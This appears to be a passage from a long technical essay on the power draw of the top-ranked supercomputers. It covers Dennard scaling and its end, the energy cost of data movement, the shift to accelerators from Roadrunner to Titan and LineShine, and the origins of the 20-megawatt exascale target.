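The top-ranked machine has changed fourteen times since the Earth Simulator. According to the table, six of the new machines used less power than the ones they replaced: BlueGene/L used 27 percent less, Tianhe-1A 42 percent, Sequoia 38 percent, TaihuLight 14 percent, Summit 34 percent and Frontier 24 percent.

The drop in power from the Earth Simulator to BlueGene/L was much larger at first. When BlueGene/L took the lead in November 2004, it had 32,768 processor cores, compared with 212,992 in 2008. If each core drew the same power in both years, the first version needed about 360 kilowatts, a ninth of the Earth Simulator's power, for twice the speed. Three years of expansion then brought BlueGene/L above 2 megawatts.

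The top-ranked machine's power fell six times, and each time the new leader was at least 2.4 times as efficient as the old one. Its power rose eight times, and in those cases the new leader was at most 2.1 times as efficient, and in four of them less efficient. This is partly arithmetic, because a new leader only has to be faster than the old one, and if it is twice as fast and three times as efficient, it must draw less power. But in the six cases where power fell, buyers could have used the whole efficiency gain to get an even faster machine at the same power, and they instead chose one that drew less.

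### Premise 2 since 1976

Premise 2 holds in the weak sense for every machine in the table. It holds in the strong sense for the long-run trend, but fails at six of the fourteen changes of leader since 2002. Power recovered after these falls. Jaguar passed the Earth Simulator's power after seven years, Fugaku passed Tianhe-2's after seven, and LineShine passed Fugaku's after six. The return to SAGE's power had taken about four decades after transistors replaced its vacuum tubes.

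The series does not show why power rose. Tianhe-2 drew 7.6 times as much power as Roadrunner, but the list does not include either machine's cost or how much power its site could deliver.

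## The end of Dennard scaling and the limit set by heat

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy each time they switched. The energy savings shrank sharply in the mid-2000s, when chips already gave off about as much heat as cheap cooling could remove. The power of the top-ranked machine rose steeply a few years later. The smaller energy savings may have caused that rise, though the order of events does not prove it.

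### Switching power

A CMOS transistor has a gate, a small electrode on a thin layer of insulator. The gate and the silicon below it form a capacitor, which stores electric charge. To switch the transistor, a circuit has to charge or drain this capacitor and the wires that lead to it. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V and draining it again turns an energy of C × V² into heat. If the clock runs at frequency f, and a fraction α of the capacitance goes through this cycle at each tick, the chip's switching power is

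P = α × C × V² × f

The fraction α is the chip's activity. Voltage has the greatest effect because power varies with its square, so cutting voltage by 10 percent saves 19 percent of the power at the same clock speed.

### Dennard's rules

Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out with colleagues how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. The rules, which Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) set out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, tell the designer to divide every dimension by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator. The designer also divides all voltages by k and multiplies by k the concentration of the impurities added to the silicon. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same. The rest follows step by step:

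- Capacitance depends on area divided by insulator thickness, so it changes by (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k.
- Current falls to 1/k.
- The delay is the time the current needs to move the charge, C × V / I, which also falls to 1/k. The clock can therefore run k times as fast.
- The energy of one switching cycle, C × V², falls to 1/k³.
- Power per transistor is that energy times the frequency, so it falls to 1/k².
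- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of the old area, so k² times as many fit on the same chip.

Power per unit area is then (1/k²) × k² = 1, the same as before.

With a shrink of k = 1.4, roughly one generation of chips, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each switches 1.4 times as fast. The chip does 2.7 times as much switching per second and gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules at k = 5, and the electrical behaviour of the small transistors closely matched the prediction.

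Manufacturers followed the rules only loosely. They kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005). They could do this because CMOS processors used about a tenth of the power of similar processors built with the older nMOS circuits. The voltage then fell roughly in step with transistor size for several generations. But power per unit area still rose 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled the clock speed each generation instead of raising it 1.4-fold. The power of a single chip rose from about one watt to more than a hundred, according to *Yearly Update*, a report for Sandia by Kogge and Resnick (2014). Chip designers thus used their energy savings to increase speed, as supercomputer buyers did according to premise 3.

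### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold a small leakage current still flows, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get across. This current grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered, at a rate that depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. The 1974 paper already noted that this relation would not scale as transistors shrank.

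According to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), a transistor in a hot chip leaks ten times as much current when its threshold voltage falls by about 100 millivolts. If a shrink divides a 300-millivolt threshold by 1.4, the threshold falls by 86 millivolts and each transistor leaks about 7 times as much. After a second such shrink, each transistor leaks about 30 times as much as at the start, and the chip has four times as many transistors.

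Leakage was once too small to matter, but by the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s it made up a significant part of the power of fast chips. Lowering the threshold voltage further would have increased their total power. Designers could still have lowered the supply voltage alone, but the chips would have run more slowly, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues note that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of switching power, so the high leakage of fast chips was a deliberate compromise.

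The table repeats the example of k = 1.4 with the voltage fixed. Each figure is a multiple of its value before the shrink.

| | Dennard's rules | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switching cycle | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
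| Transistors per unit area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

With a faster clock, heat per unit area nearly doubles in one generation and roughly quadruples in two. Even at the old clock speed, it rises by 40 percent per generation. Engineers call the result "dark silicon", meaning that a chip has more transistors than it can run at the same time.

This mattered more because chips were already hot. In a 2014 speech that Lipsky (2014) reported in *ISSCC Keynote*, Horowitz put the limit for desktop and server chips at around 100 watts. The limit was largely economic, since liquid can remove far more heat than a fan but costs more. Makers of AI chips have since accepted that cost, and their largest chips now draw more than a kilowatt.

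### Flat clocks and many cores

Kogge and Resnick averaged the ten fastest machines on each year's TOP500 lists. Clock speeds rose quickly until 2004 and then stopped rising. Until then each chip had one core (a complete processor), and afterward the number of cores per chip grew about 1.3-fold a year. LINPACK speed grew about 1.8-fold a year before and after the change. The semiconductor industry's 2006 roadmap still predicted 20-gigahertz clocks by 2012. Kogge and Resnick think the transistors could have supported this, but heat kept actual chips at about 3 gigahertz.

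Many slow cores use less energy than one fast core because they can run at a lower voltage. In the 2006 measurements by Dennard, Cai and Kumar, energy per operation was proportional to voltage raised to the power 2.5, so a voltage 20 percent lower would save 43 percent of the energy. They projected that shrinking transistors twice more, with a modest cut in voltage, would allow four times as many processors on a chip, each about a third faster, for the same total power.

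To keep getting faster, supercomputers needed far more parallelism. ASCI Red had to complete about 9,000 operations per clock cycle to reach its peak speed in 1997. Frontier, with a peak of 1.68 exaflop/s and a clock just under 2 gigahertz, has to complete nearly a billion. Weapons and weather laboratories had already divided their programs among thousands of processors, so they were better prepared for this than most computer users. But in Kogge and Resnick's data, memory per core grew by more than half each year from 2000 to 2004, then stayed level or shrank.

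### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Sending a bit along a wire also requires charging the wire's capacitance, which grows with its length. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but a wire across a chip or to a separate memory chip is about as long as before. The energy needed for arithmetic therefore fell much faster than the energy needed to move data.

*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares Horowitz's widely used 2014 energy estimates for 45-nanometre chips with Google's later figures for 7-nanometre chips. The energy needed for a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching 64 bits from conventional external memory took at least 1,300 picojoules in both generations. The fetch thus went from using about 350 times as much energy as the multiplication to about 1,000 times as much. Memory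 stacked close to the processor reduces the energy per fetch to between 250 and 450 picojoules. Lee works for SK Hynix, which sells such memory.

Distance also affects energy use within a chip. Google's figures, as *Exstill* (2026) summarises them, show that the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between the two generations, while the energy needed to send a signal along a given length of wire fell by a factor of less than two. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip. Sending a whole 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about as much energy as 64 operations.

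Programs can save much of this energy by using each number many times after fetching it. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) explains the method for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in LINPACK. A simple program that multiplies two n × n matrices fetches about one number from external memory for each of its n³ multiplications. If the program works on blocks of b × b numbers that fit on the chip, it needs about 2/b fetches per multiplication.

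Pedram and colleagues put the combined energy of a 64-bit multiplication and addition at 25 picojoules, and that of a fetch from external memory at 2,560 picojoules. The simple program therefore uses about a hundred times as much energy for fetching as for arithmetic. With blocks of 200 × 200 numbers, which take up 320 kilobytes each, fetching and arithmetic use about the same amount of energy, and larger blocks reduce the energy used for fetching further.

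Many scientific programs can't reuse their data like this. LineShine runs the HPCG benchmark at only one percent of its LINPACK speed, so each operation would take about 50 times as much energy even if the machine drew half as much power. Efficiency figures based on LINPACK therefore overstate how efficiently large machines run such programs.

The energy needed to move data also limits how much new hardware could save. According to *Processing Data Where It Makes Sense* (2019), data movement takes 40 percent of total system energy in scientific applications. If new hardware cut all other energy use to zero but left data movement unchanged, energy efficiency would improve only 2.5-fold. A whole machine could achieve a hundredfold efficiency gain, such as the one imec claims, only if memory and wiring improved nearly as much as logic.

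### Koomey's law and the slowdown

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, and his colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.6 years since the first electronic computers, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. Koomey re-examined the data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling.

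Supercomputers did somewhat better for a while. Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, a study with the chipmaker AMD, found a doubling every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. The rate was the same for the top machine and for the whole TOP500. Benhari and colleagues tracked the most efficient machine on each list, whose efficiency rose from 4.5 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 in 2023, a doubling about every 2.6 years. (Their figure of 2.83 years is for operations per kilogram of carbon dioxide, so it also depends on how countries generate electricity.)

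Progress has since been much slower. In 2025 Benhari and colleagues noted that the best efficiency had stagnated in the latest lists. The efficiency record rose by only 12 percent from late 2023 to June 2026, and at that rate would take about 16 years to double.

### Did slower efficiency gains raise the power of the top machine?

The end of Dennard scaling might explain the growth in the largest supercomputers' power use. On this account, efficiency improved more slowly after about 2005, and buyers who still wanted the usual gains in speed got them by using more power.

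The growth in power does not match the timing of the end of Dennard scaling, around 2005, well. The top machine's power was already growing by about 10 percent a year long before then. After 2013, when its efficiency grew more slowly than in any earlier period, its power grew by only 7 percent a year. Benhari and colleagues found that the average power of the leading machines was almost constant from 2014 to 2018 and then doubled by 2022, even though efficiency was improving faster in those later years as more machines used accelerators.

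Only the years from 2008 to 2013, when power grew by half each year, fit well with the idea that extra power made up for slower efficiency gains. If efficiency had kept growing at its 1997–2008 rate after Roadrunner, Tianhe-2 would have drawn about 6 megawatts instead of 18. But that result depends on Roadrunner's unusual efficiency. If Jaguar is the dividing point instead, efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year before 2009 and slightly faster from then until 2013, so there was no slowdown to make up for.

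The slow growth of power after 2013 does not show that heat had stopped mattering. Slower efficiency gains need not lead to higher power, because buyers can accept a slower machine instead, and after 2013 they largely did. If the top machine's speed had kept doubling every year, with the same gains in efficiency, the 2026 machine would draw more than 5 gigawatts.

This reply is persuasive, but it changes the claim. The end of Dennard scaling meant that extra speed required more power, and another factor determined how much of that power buyers would accept.

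The end of Dennard scaling also directly raises the power draw of the machine that a fixed budget buys, if a given area of silicon costs the same in each generation. Under Dennard's rules, speed per dollar and speed per watt both improve 2.7-fold when k = 1.4, so the same budget buys a machine that draws the same power. With voltage and clock speed fixed, speed per dollar improves 1.96-fold but speed per watt only 1.4-fold. The ratio a / e in the power formula is then 1.4, so the same budget buys a machine that draws 40 percent more power. Borkar (2013) expected roughly these conditions down to 5 nanometres, with nearly flat voltage and clock speed and 1.75 to 2 times as many transistors per unit area in each generation. In practice, silicon has become more expensive per unit area, which reduces the effect. Designers have also saved energy in ways this calculation leaves out, such as specialised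 circuits.

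## Cell processors, graphics processors and a top machine without them

Roadrunner, which took first place in June 2008, was the first top-ranked machine to combine ordinary server processors with accelerators that did nearly all the arithmetic. Accelerators use the same CMOS transistors as other chips, so adding them was a smaller change than replacing tubes with transistors. The effect on a machine's size is clearest at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where engineers put accelerators into the cabinets of an existing machine and made it ten times as fast on 18 percent more power.

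### Why accelerators do more arithmetic per watt

Designers build a general-purpose core to run a single list of instructions as fast as possible. The core starts several instructions at once, so it has to check which ones need results from others. Henning and White explain in *Trailblazing with Roadrunner*, an article from Los Alamos, that the number of logic gates needed for these checks grows very quickly. The core also guesses which way the program will branch and rearranges instructions while it waits for data. Fetching a number from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so the core needs large caches to keep copies of recently used data. All this circuitry draws power without doing any arithmetic.

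Accelerators leave most of it out. In a graphics processor (GPU), many small arithmetic units share one set of control logic, and a single instruction typically makes 32 threads, or strands of a program, do the same operation on different numbers. If handling an instruction takes an energy c, the operation itself takes a, and n operations share the instruction, then

energy per operation = a + c / n

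Horowitz estimated in 2014 that, on 45-nanometre chips, c is about 70 picojoules and a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.7. A multiplication with its own instruction therefore uses about 74 picojoules, and one that shares its instruction with 31 others uses about 6. The real saving is smaller, because each operation still reads its own inputs and stores its own result, and ordinary processors also have vector instructions.

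Accelerators also run at lower clock speeds, which allows a lower voltage. The GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in 2012 ran at 0.73 gigahertz, a third of the clock speed of the CPUs beside them.

A further saving comes from leaving data movement to the programmer. Each of the eight arithmetic cores in Roadrunner's accelerator had 256 kilobytes of its own memory and no cache. The programmer wrote commands to bring in the next block of data while the core worked on the current one. GPUs mostly handle the delay in fetching data by keeping thousands of threads ready and switching to another whenever one has to wait.

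Fourestey and colleagues compare chips from about 2012 and give a theoretical peak of 1.44 gigaflop/s per watt for an Intel server processor and 5.83 for an Nvidia GPU, about four times as much.

But a single thread runs slowly on an accelerator. When threads that share instructions take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another and leaves some of its units idle each time. Most accelerators have also had their own memory, so data had to move back and forth between accelerator and processor. Old programs gain nothing until someone rewrites them. According to Henning and White, a program moved to Roadrunner unchanged could reach only 3.5 percent of the machine's peak speed.

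### Roadrunner and Tianhe-1A

IBM built Roadrunner for Los Alamos around the PowerXCell 8i, which TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes as an advanced version of the PlayStation 3's processor. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* lists 12,240 of these chips, with a combined peak of 1.33 petaflop/s. The machine's 6,120 AMD server processors added only 0.04 petaflop/s. Roadrunner passed one petaflop/s on LINPACK while drawing 2.35 megawatts.

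How much power the accelerators saved depends on what Roadrunner is compared with. HPCwire's *the view from the top* (2008) estimated that a petaflop/s machine with only ordinary processors would need at least 5 megawatts, not counting cooling. Oak Ridge's Jaguar, a machine of this kind, reached 1.059 petaflop/s that November, and Henning and White say it needed almost 2.8 times Roadrunner's power. But ordinary processors were improving quickly. By June 2009 the best systems with Intel's newest chips reached 273 megaflop/s per watt, according to TOP500, and a machine that efficient would have needed 3.8 megawatts to match Roadrunner's score. By these comparisons, the accelerators saved somewhere between 40 and 65 percent of the power.

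Los Alamos National Laboratory called the machine's low power consumption an important advantage because building a larger facility would have been expensive and slow. This suggests that the building, as well as the budget, limited the machine's size.

Tianhe-1A, in the Chinese city of Tianjin, took first place in November 2010 with 7,168 Nvidia GPUs and twice as many Intel processors. It drew 4.04 megawatts, while a machine as efficient as Jaguar, the previous leader, would have needed about 10 megawatts for the same LINPACK score. But Tianhe-1A reached only 55 percent of its theoretical peak, compared with 75 percent for Jaguar, partly because it was hard to supply the GPUs with data fast enough.

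### Jaguar becomes Titan

The effect of accelerators is hard to isolate by comparing machines at different sites, because their networks, cooling and budgets also differ. Comparing Jaguar before and after Oak Ridge's upgrade avoids much of this problem, because the laboratory kept the same room, the same 200 cabinets and the same number of nodes, 18,688.

The upgrade had two stages. In early 2012 engineers replaced the two six-core processors in each node with one newer sixteen-core processor and installed a new network. Later that year they put an Nvidia GPU where the second processor had been, and Oak Ridge renamed the machine Titan.

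| Machine | Each node contained | LINPACK score | Machine power | Megaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar, November 2009 | two six-core processors | 1.76 petaflop/s | 6.95 MW | 253 |
| Jaguar, June 2012 | one sixteen-core processor | 1.94 petaflop/s | 5.14 MW | 377 |
| Titan, November 2012 | one sixteen-core processor, one GPU | 17.6 petaflop/s | 8.21 MW | 2,140 |

Efficiency improved 8.5-fold from Jaguar to Titan. The newer processors and network account for a factor of 1.5, and the GPUs for a factor of 5.7. In the power formula, g × a was 10 and e was 8.5, so power rose by a factor of 1.18. Oak Ridge saved about $20 million by reusing Jaguar's power and cooling equipment, which also limited how much power Titan could draw.

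Jaguar's 6.95 megawatts is the least reliable number in the table. The list gave almost the same figure a year earlier, when Jaguar still had four-core processors, so Oak Ridge may not have measured the power again.

LINPACK also suits GPUs unusually well. Fourestey and colleagues ran a Swiss weather model on two Cray machines, one of the same type as Titan and the other with a second processor in place of each GPU. The GPU machine produced a forecast in 70 percent of the time and used 54 percent of the energy. This was a 1.85-fold improvement in energy efficiency, far less than the 5.7-fold gain on LINPACK. Even this smaller gain required the Swiss weather service to adapt the whole model for GPUs.

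### Why the Cell line ended and GPUs lasted

Sony, Toshiba and IBM developed the Cell processor together, mainly for the PlayStation 3. In 2009 IBM dropped plans for a larger successor to the version in Roadrunner. Los Alamos switched Roadrunner off in March 2013, less than five years after it took first place.

The video game market helped pay for both Cell and GPUs, so that money alone can't explain why only GPUs survived. A console has to run the same games throughout its life, so Sony needed cheaper versions of Cell each year, not faster ones. PC gamers kept buying faster graphics cards, which paid for a new GPU design every year or two. Cell also depended on one large customer, Sony, which chose an AMD chip for its next console. The original Cell was slow at 64-bit arithmetic, and few customers bought the version IBM had designed for scientific work.

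The other difference was programming. A program that used all of Roadrunner needed code for three kinds of core: the AMD cores, the general-purpose core in each Cell chip, and the eight arithmetic cores beside it. Henning and White expected most investment in programming tools to go to single chips and desktop machines, because large hybrid clusters were too small a market. They were right, and that investment helped GPUs. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, an extension of C that ran on ordinary gaming cards. A student could learn it on a home computer, and a program written for one generation of GPUs would usually run on the next.

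AI later became a second, larger market for GPUs. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, on two gaming cards. Within about a decade Nvidia was earning more from data centres than from games. In 2017 it began adding matrix units to its data-centre GPUs, mainly for AI. These circuits multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Summit, which Oak Ridge installed in 2018, had more than 27,000 of these GPUs and was nearly seven times as efficient as Titan.

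By June 2026, 277 of the 500 machines on the list had accelerators, up from 255 six months earlier, according to TOP500. AI customers made accelerators cheap for scientists, but they have little use for 64-bit arithmetic and now want a different chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips put far more of their circuits into short number formats. None of the ten most energy-efficient machines on the list uses Blackwell, and all ten use earlier accelerators from 2022 or 2023.

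### Processors that kept pace

Some processor-only machines had been as efficient as machines with accelerators all along. IBM's Sequoia, which led the list just before Titan, was slightly more efficient than Titan, and Japan's Fugaku, in 2020, was slightly more efficient than Summit. Sequoia and Fugaku used many fairly simple cores with wide vector units and modest clock speeds, which gave some of the same energy savings without a separate chip.

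Fugaku had the advantage of a newer manufacturing process than Summit. Nvidia's own GPU machine, Selene, also dates from 2020 and used chips of the same 7-nanometre generation as Fugaku's. It reached about 24,000 megaflop/s per watt, compared with Fugaku's 14,800, so GPUs were about 1.6 times as efficient on similar transistors. They also cost less to develop per chip sold, because Fugaku's processor had few other buyers.

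LineShine, installed in Shenzhen, returns to the processor-only design. Its LX2 processor has 304 cores, a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflop/s and a power of 690 watts (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). The machine has about 45,000 of these processors, which together would draw 31 of its 42.2 megawatts.

Each LX2 core has a matrix unit that takes two lists of eight 64-bit numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and adds each of the 64 products to a number in a stored table. It does these 128 operations, 64 multiplications and 64 additions, in one clock cycle. At 1.55 gigahertz, 304 such cores reach the 60.3 teraflop/s. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts the matrix unit's peak at about four times that of the core's ordinary vector instructions.

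Three quarters of LineShine's speed therefore comes from circuits that do much the same job as those in GPUs. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* says that building these circuits into the processor removes the delay of moving data to a separate chip. AMD's MI300A chip, used in El Capitan, has a similar design, combining processor and GPU cores that share one memory.

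### LineShine and El Capitan in 64-bit arithmetic

The two machines are similar in size, with about 45,000 main chips each and theoretical peaks of 2.74 and 2.82 exaflop/s. LineShine has the higher LINPACK score because it reaches a larger share of its peak.

LineShine's theoretical peak per watt is about 32 percent below El Capitan's, but its LINPACK speed per watt is only 15 percent below. Lockwood (2026), a supercomputing specialist, notes in *ISC'26 recap*, an account of the conference where LineShine made its debut, that a processor-only machine loses no time copying data to accelerators. This can't explain why the gap with El Capitan is smaller on LINPACK, because El Capitan's chips don't need such copying either. JUPITER, which has Nvidia accelerators, also reaches 82 percent of its peak on LINPACK, slightly more than LineShine.

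The efficiency gap also depends on which power figure is right for El Capitan. The TOP500 lists 29.7 megawatts, while Dongarra lists 36, which would make El Capitan slightly less efficient than LineShine. The TOP500 figure is better for this comparison because it is for the benchmark run, while Dongarra's may be a rating for the whole system.

A processor-only machine might be able to do better than LineShine. LineShine's builders haven't disclosed who made the LX2 or with what process, and Lockwood thinks its fast memory is an older type that Chinese manufacturers can produce. American export controls keep the Shenzhen centre from buying the newest foreign chips. With equally advanced manufacturing, the gap to El Capitan might shrink or disappear. A machine clearly doesn't need separate accelerators to lead in 64-bit work, but the most efficient machine on the list has them and is still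 40 percent more efficient than LineShine.

### LineShine in AI arithmetic

LineShine did less well with short number formats, coming only fourth on the TOP500's mixed-precision test. JUPITER scored almost the same, though its 64-bit speed is less than half of LineShine's. JUPITER drew 15.8 megawatts during its LINPACK run, well under half of LineShine's power, so it is probably more than twice as efficient on the mixed-precision test.

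The design of the LX2 explains most of this. Its peak is only four times as high in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, and LineShine's score on the mixed-precision test was 3.6 times its LINPACK score, so better software could add little. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, makes a useful comparison because it draws almost the same power:

| Chip | Power | 64-bit peak | 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
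| LX2 | 690 W | 60 teraflop/s | 241 teraflop/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 67 teraflop/s | 989 teraflop/s |

The H100 is barely faster than LineShine's processor at 64-bit arithmetic but four times as fast at 16-bit. The whole LineShine machine has a peak 16-bit speed of 11 exaflop/s, about the same as 11,000 H100s. Newer AI chips are further ahead.

Lockwood writes that LineShine doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, but Dongarra lists a peak speed for 8-bit whole numbers. Lockwood may mean 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are now common in AI training and aren't in Dongarra's list. Lockwood also expects the LX2's matrix units to be less energy-efficient than a GPU's on the very large matrices of AI models, but better suited to the small, irregular matrices in many simulations.

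LineShine can still train AI models. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports measurements of a program that trains models of the forces between atoms, run on LineShine and another Chinese exascale machine. But a developer training a frontier model on LX2 processors would need about four times as much chip power as with H100s for the same peak 16-bit speed.

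### What Oak Ridge did with the gain

Oak Ridge has installed three leading machines with accelerators since Jaguar, and the factors below compare each with the one before it.

| Change | Speed | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar (2009) to Titan (2012) | 10 | 8.5 | 1.18 |
| Titan to Summit (2018) | 8.5 | 6.9 | 1.23 |
| Summit to Frontier (2022) | 8.0 | 3.6 | 2.25 |

In the first two changes, Oak Ridge kept its machines' power use roughly level and used nearly all of the efficiency gain to increase speed, as premise 3 describes. In the third, efficiency improved much less, but speed still rose eightfold because power use more than doubled. Three changes are too few to establish a rule, but the increase in speed varied much less than the increase in power. The laboratory seems to have wanted a machine eight to ten times as fast each time and to have accepted the power this required.

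Floor space did not grow with power. Titan had 200 cabinets, which drew about 41 kilowatts each. Frontier has 74, according to Dongarra, and each draws about 300 kilowatts. LineShine draws 18 times as much power as Roadrunner but covers 333 square metres, compared with Roadrunner's 480.

The old electrical supply did not remain a limit either. Oak Ridge removed Titan in 2019 and put Frontier in the same space, after installing enough new power and cooling for Frontier to draw nearly three times as much power as Titan.

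## The 20-megawatt target for exascale

Records show how much power most leading machines drew, but not how much more or less their buyers would have accepted. Exascale is an exception. In 2007, fifteen years before Frontier reached an exaflop/s, American planners decided that an exascale machine should draw no more than 20 megawatts. Frontier came within 6 percent of that limit, but El Capitan exceeds it by about half and Aurora draws nearly twice the limit.

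### Who set the limit, and why

In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame to lead a study of how to build, by 2015, computers a thousand times as capable as the petascale machines that planners expected for 2010. His group of about twenty engineers finished its report, the *ExaScale Computing Study*, in September 2008. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints it.

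The study limits the largest machine to 500 racks and 20 megawatts. Both figures came from DARPA, according to Kogge's 2011 article in IEEE Spectrum. The study justifies them by starting from the floor space and power of a petascale machine and allowing roughly twice as much. It adds that 20 megawatts was somewhat more than the largest machines of the day used, but not so much that only special national defence sites could house the computer. The study hardly considers cost, because the group decided to leave it out.

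The builders of Frontier give a different explanation. Atchley, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier*, derive the limit from the electricity bill. Around 2008, one loose definition of a supercomputer was whatever $100 million would buy. Over a service life of five years, that is $20 million a year. The US Department of Energy, which owns Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, reckons that a megawatt costs about $1 million a year. So

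($100 million / 5 years) / ($1 million per megawatt per year) = 20 megawatts

Above that level, the electricity would cost more than the machine. A constant one-megawatt load uses 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, so the rule implies a price of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. American industrial customers paid about 7 cents in 2008, so the rule probably includes the cost of cooling.

This derivation dates from fifteen years later, and Atchley and colleagues note that the 2008 group did not consider cost when it set its targets. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper from Energy Department laboratories, also keeps the limit at 20 megawatts even though the expected price had risen to as much as $200 million, for which the same rule would give 40 megawatts. DARPA therefore probably had the size of existing sites in mind, and the electricity bill gave the Energy Department a reason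 to keep the number.

The limit covers only the power used by the computer itself. By the study's estimate, data centres of the time drew 2.6 to 3.1 watts from the grid for each watt that reached the electronics, so a 20-megawatt computer would have needed 52 to 63 megawatts. Cooling and power conversion now waste far less, so the same computer would need a much smaller electrical supply.

### Fifty gigaflops per watt

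A speed target and a power limit together fix the efficiency a machine needs:

10¹⁸ FLOP/s / 20,000,000 watts = 50 gigaflop/s per watt

Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, delivered 0.44 gigaflop/s per watt. At that efficiency, an exaflop/s machine would have needed 2.3 gigawatts. Kogge calculated that a version of Blue Waters, a petascale machine then under construction in Illinois, would need 1.5 gigawatts if it were a hundred times as large.

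Going from 0.44 to 50 gigaflops per watt is a 114-fold improvement. To achieve it by 2015, engineers would have had to nearly double efficiency every year for seven years. The study's trend line for leading machines rose only 1.44-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Roadrunner, efficiency would reach 50 gigaflops per watt after 13 years, in 2021. A planner who insisted on both the speed and the power limit would therefore have had to accept a later date.

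### What the study projected for 2015

The group worked out three designs. The first used ordinary server processors. In 2015 it would have drawn 77 megawatts for a peak of only 0.07 exaflop/s, or about 1.1 gigawatts per exaflop/s. Even that was optimistic, because if the energy needed to move each bit of data did not fall at all, the same power would give only 0.005 exaflop/s. The second design used many small, slow processors, as IBM's Blue Gene machines did. It came much closer to the target but still fell short by a factor of about ten.

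The group created the third design from scratch and assumed chips that nobody had yet tried commercially at that scale. The table breaks down the design's power use.

| What the estimate includes | Power for one exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuits at the normal voltage for 2013 | 29 MW |
| The same circuits at a lower voltage and about half the clock speed | 11 MW |
| Plus the registers and small memories in each core | 23 MW |
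| Whole machine, with main memory, network and leakage | 67.7 MW |

Arithmetic takes only about a sixth of the total power, and most of the rest goes to storing and moving data. The group also saved power by giving the machine 3.6 petabytes of main memory. Elsewhere, the group estimated that an exascale machine would need about 10 petabytes to run LINPACK in a reasonable time, and about 100 petabytes to handle as wide a range of problems as petascale machines would.

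The 67.7-megawatt figure makes the design look less efficient than it is beside today's machines, because the study counts a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, while LINPACK counts two. On LINPACK's count, the design has a peak of about two exaflop/s. If it sustained 65 to 80 percent of that, as the recent top-ranked machines do, it would need 42 to 52 megawatts per exaflop/s, still more than twice the target.

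Atchley and colleagues say the study's projections range from 68 to 155 megawatts per exaflop/s. The upper figure seems to be a misreading. The study lists a 155-megawatt machine built from server processors, but that machine is for 2018 and later and has a peak of at most 0.16 exaflop/s.

Other early estimates were far above 20 megawatts. Slides from 2007 by NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, cite a departmental report that estimated an exascale machine would need 130 megawatts.

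### The research that followed

The study mainly recommended more research on energy, particularly the energy used to move data. It influenced DARPA's Ubiquitous High Performance Computing programme, which began in 2010 and aimed for a petaflop/s in a single rack on no more than 57 kilowatts. A thousand such racks would have delivered an exaflop/s on up to 57 megawatts, so even DARPA's follow-up did not require 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, though the 57 kilowatts may have included cooling.

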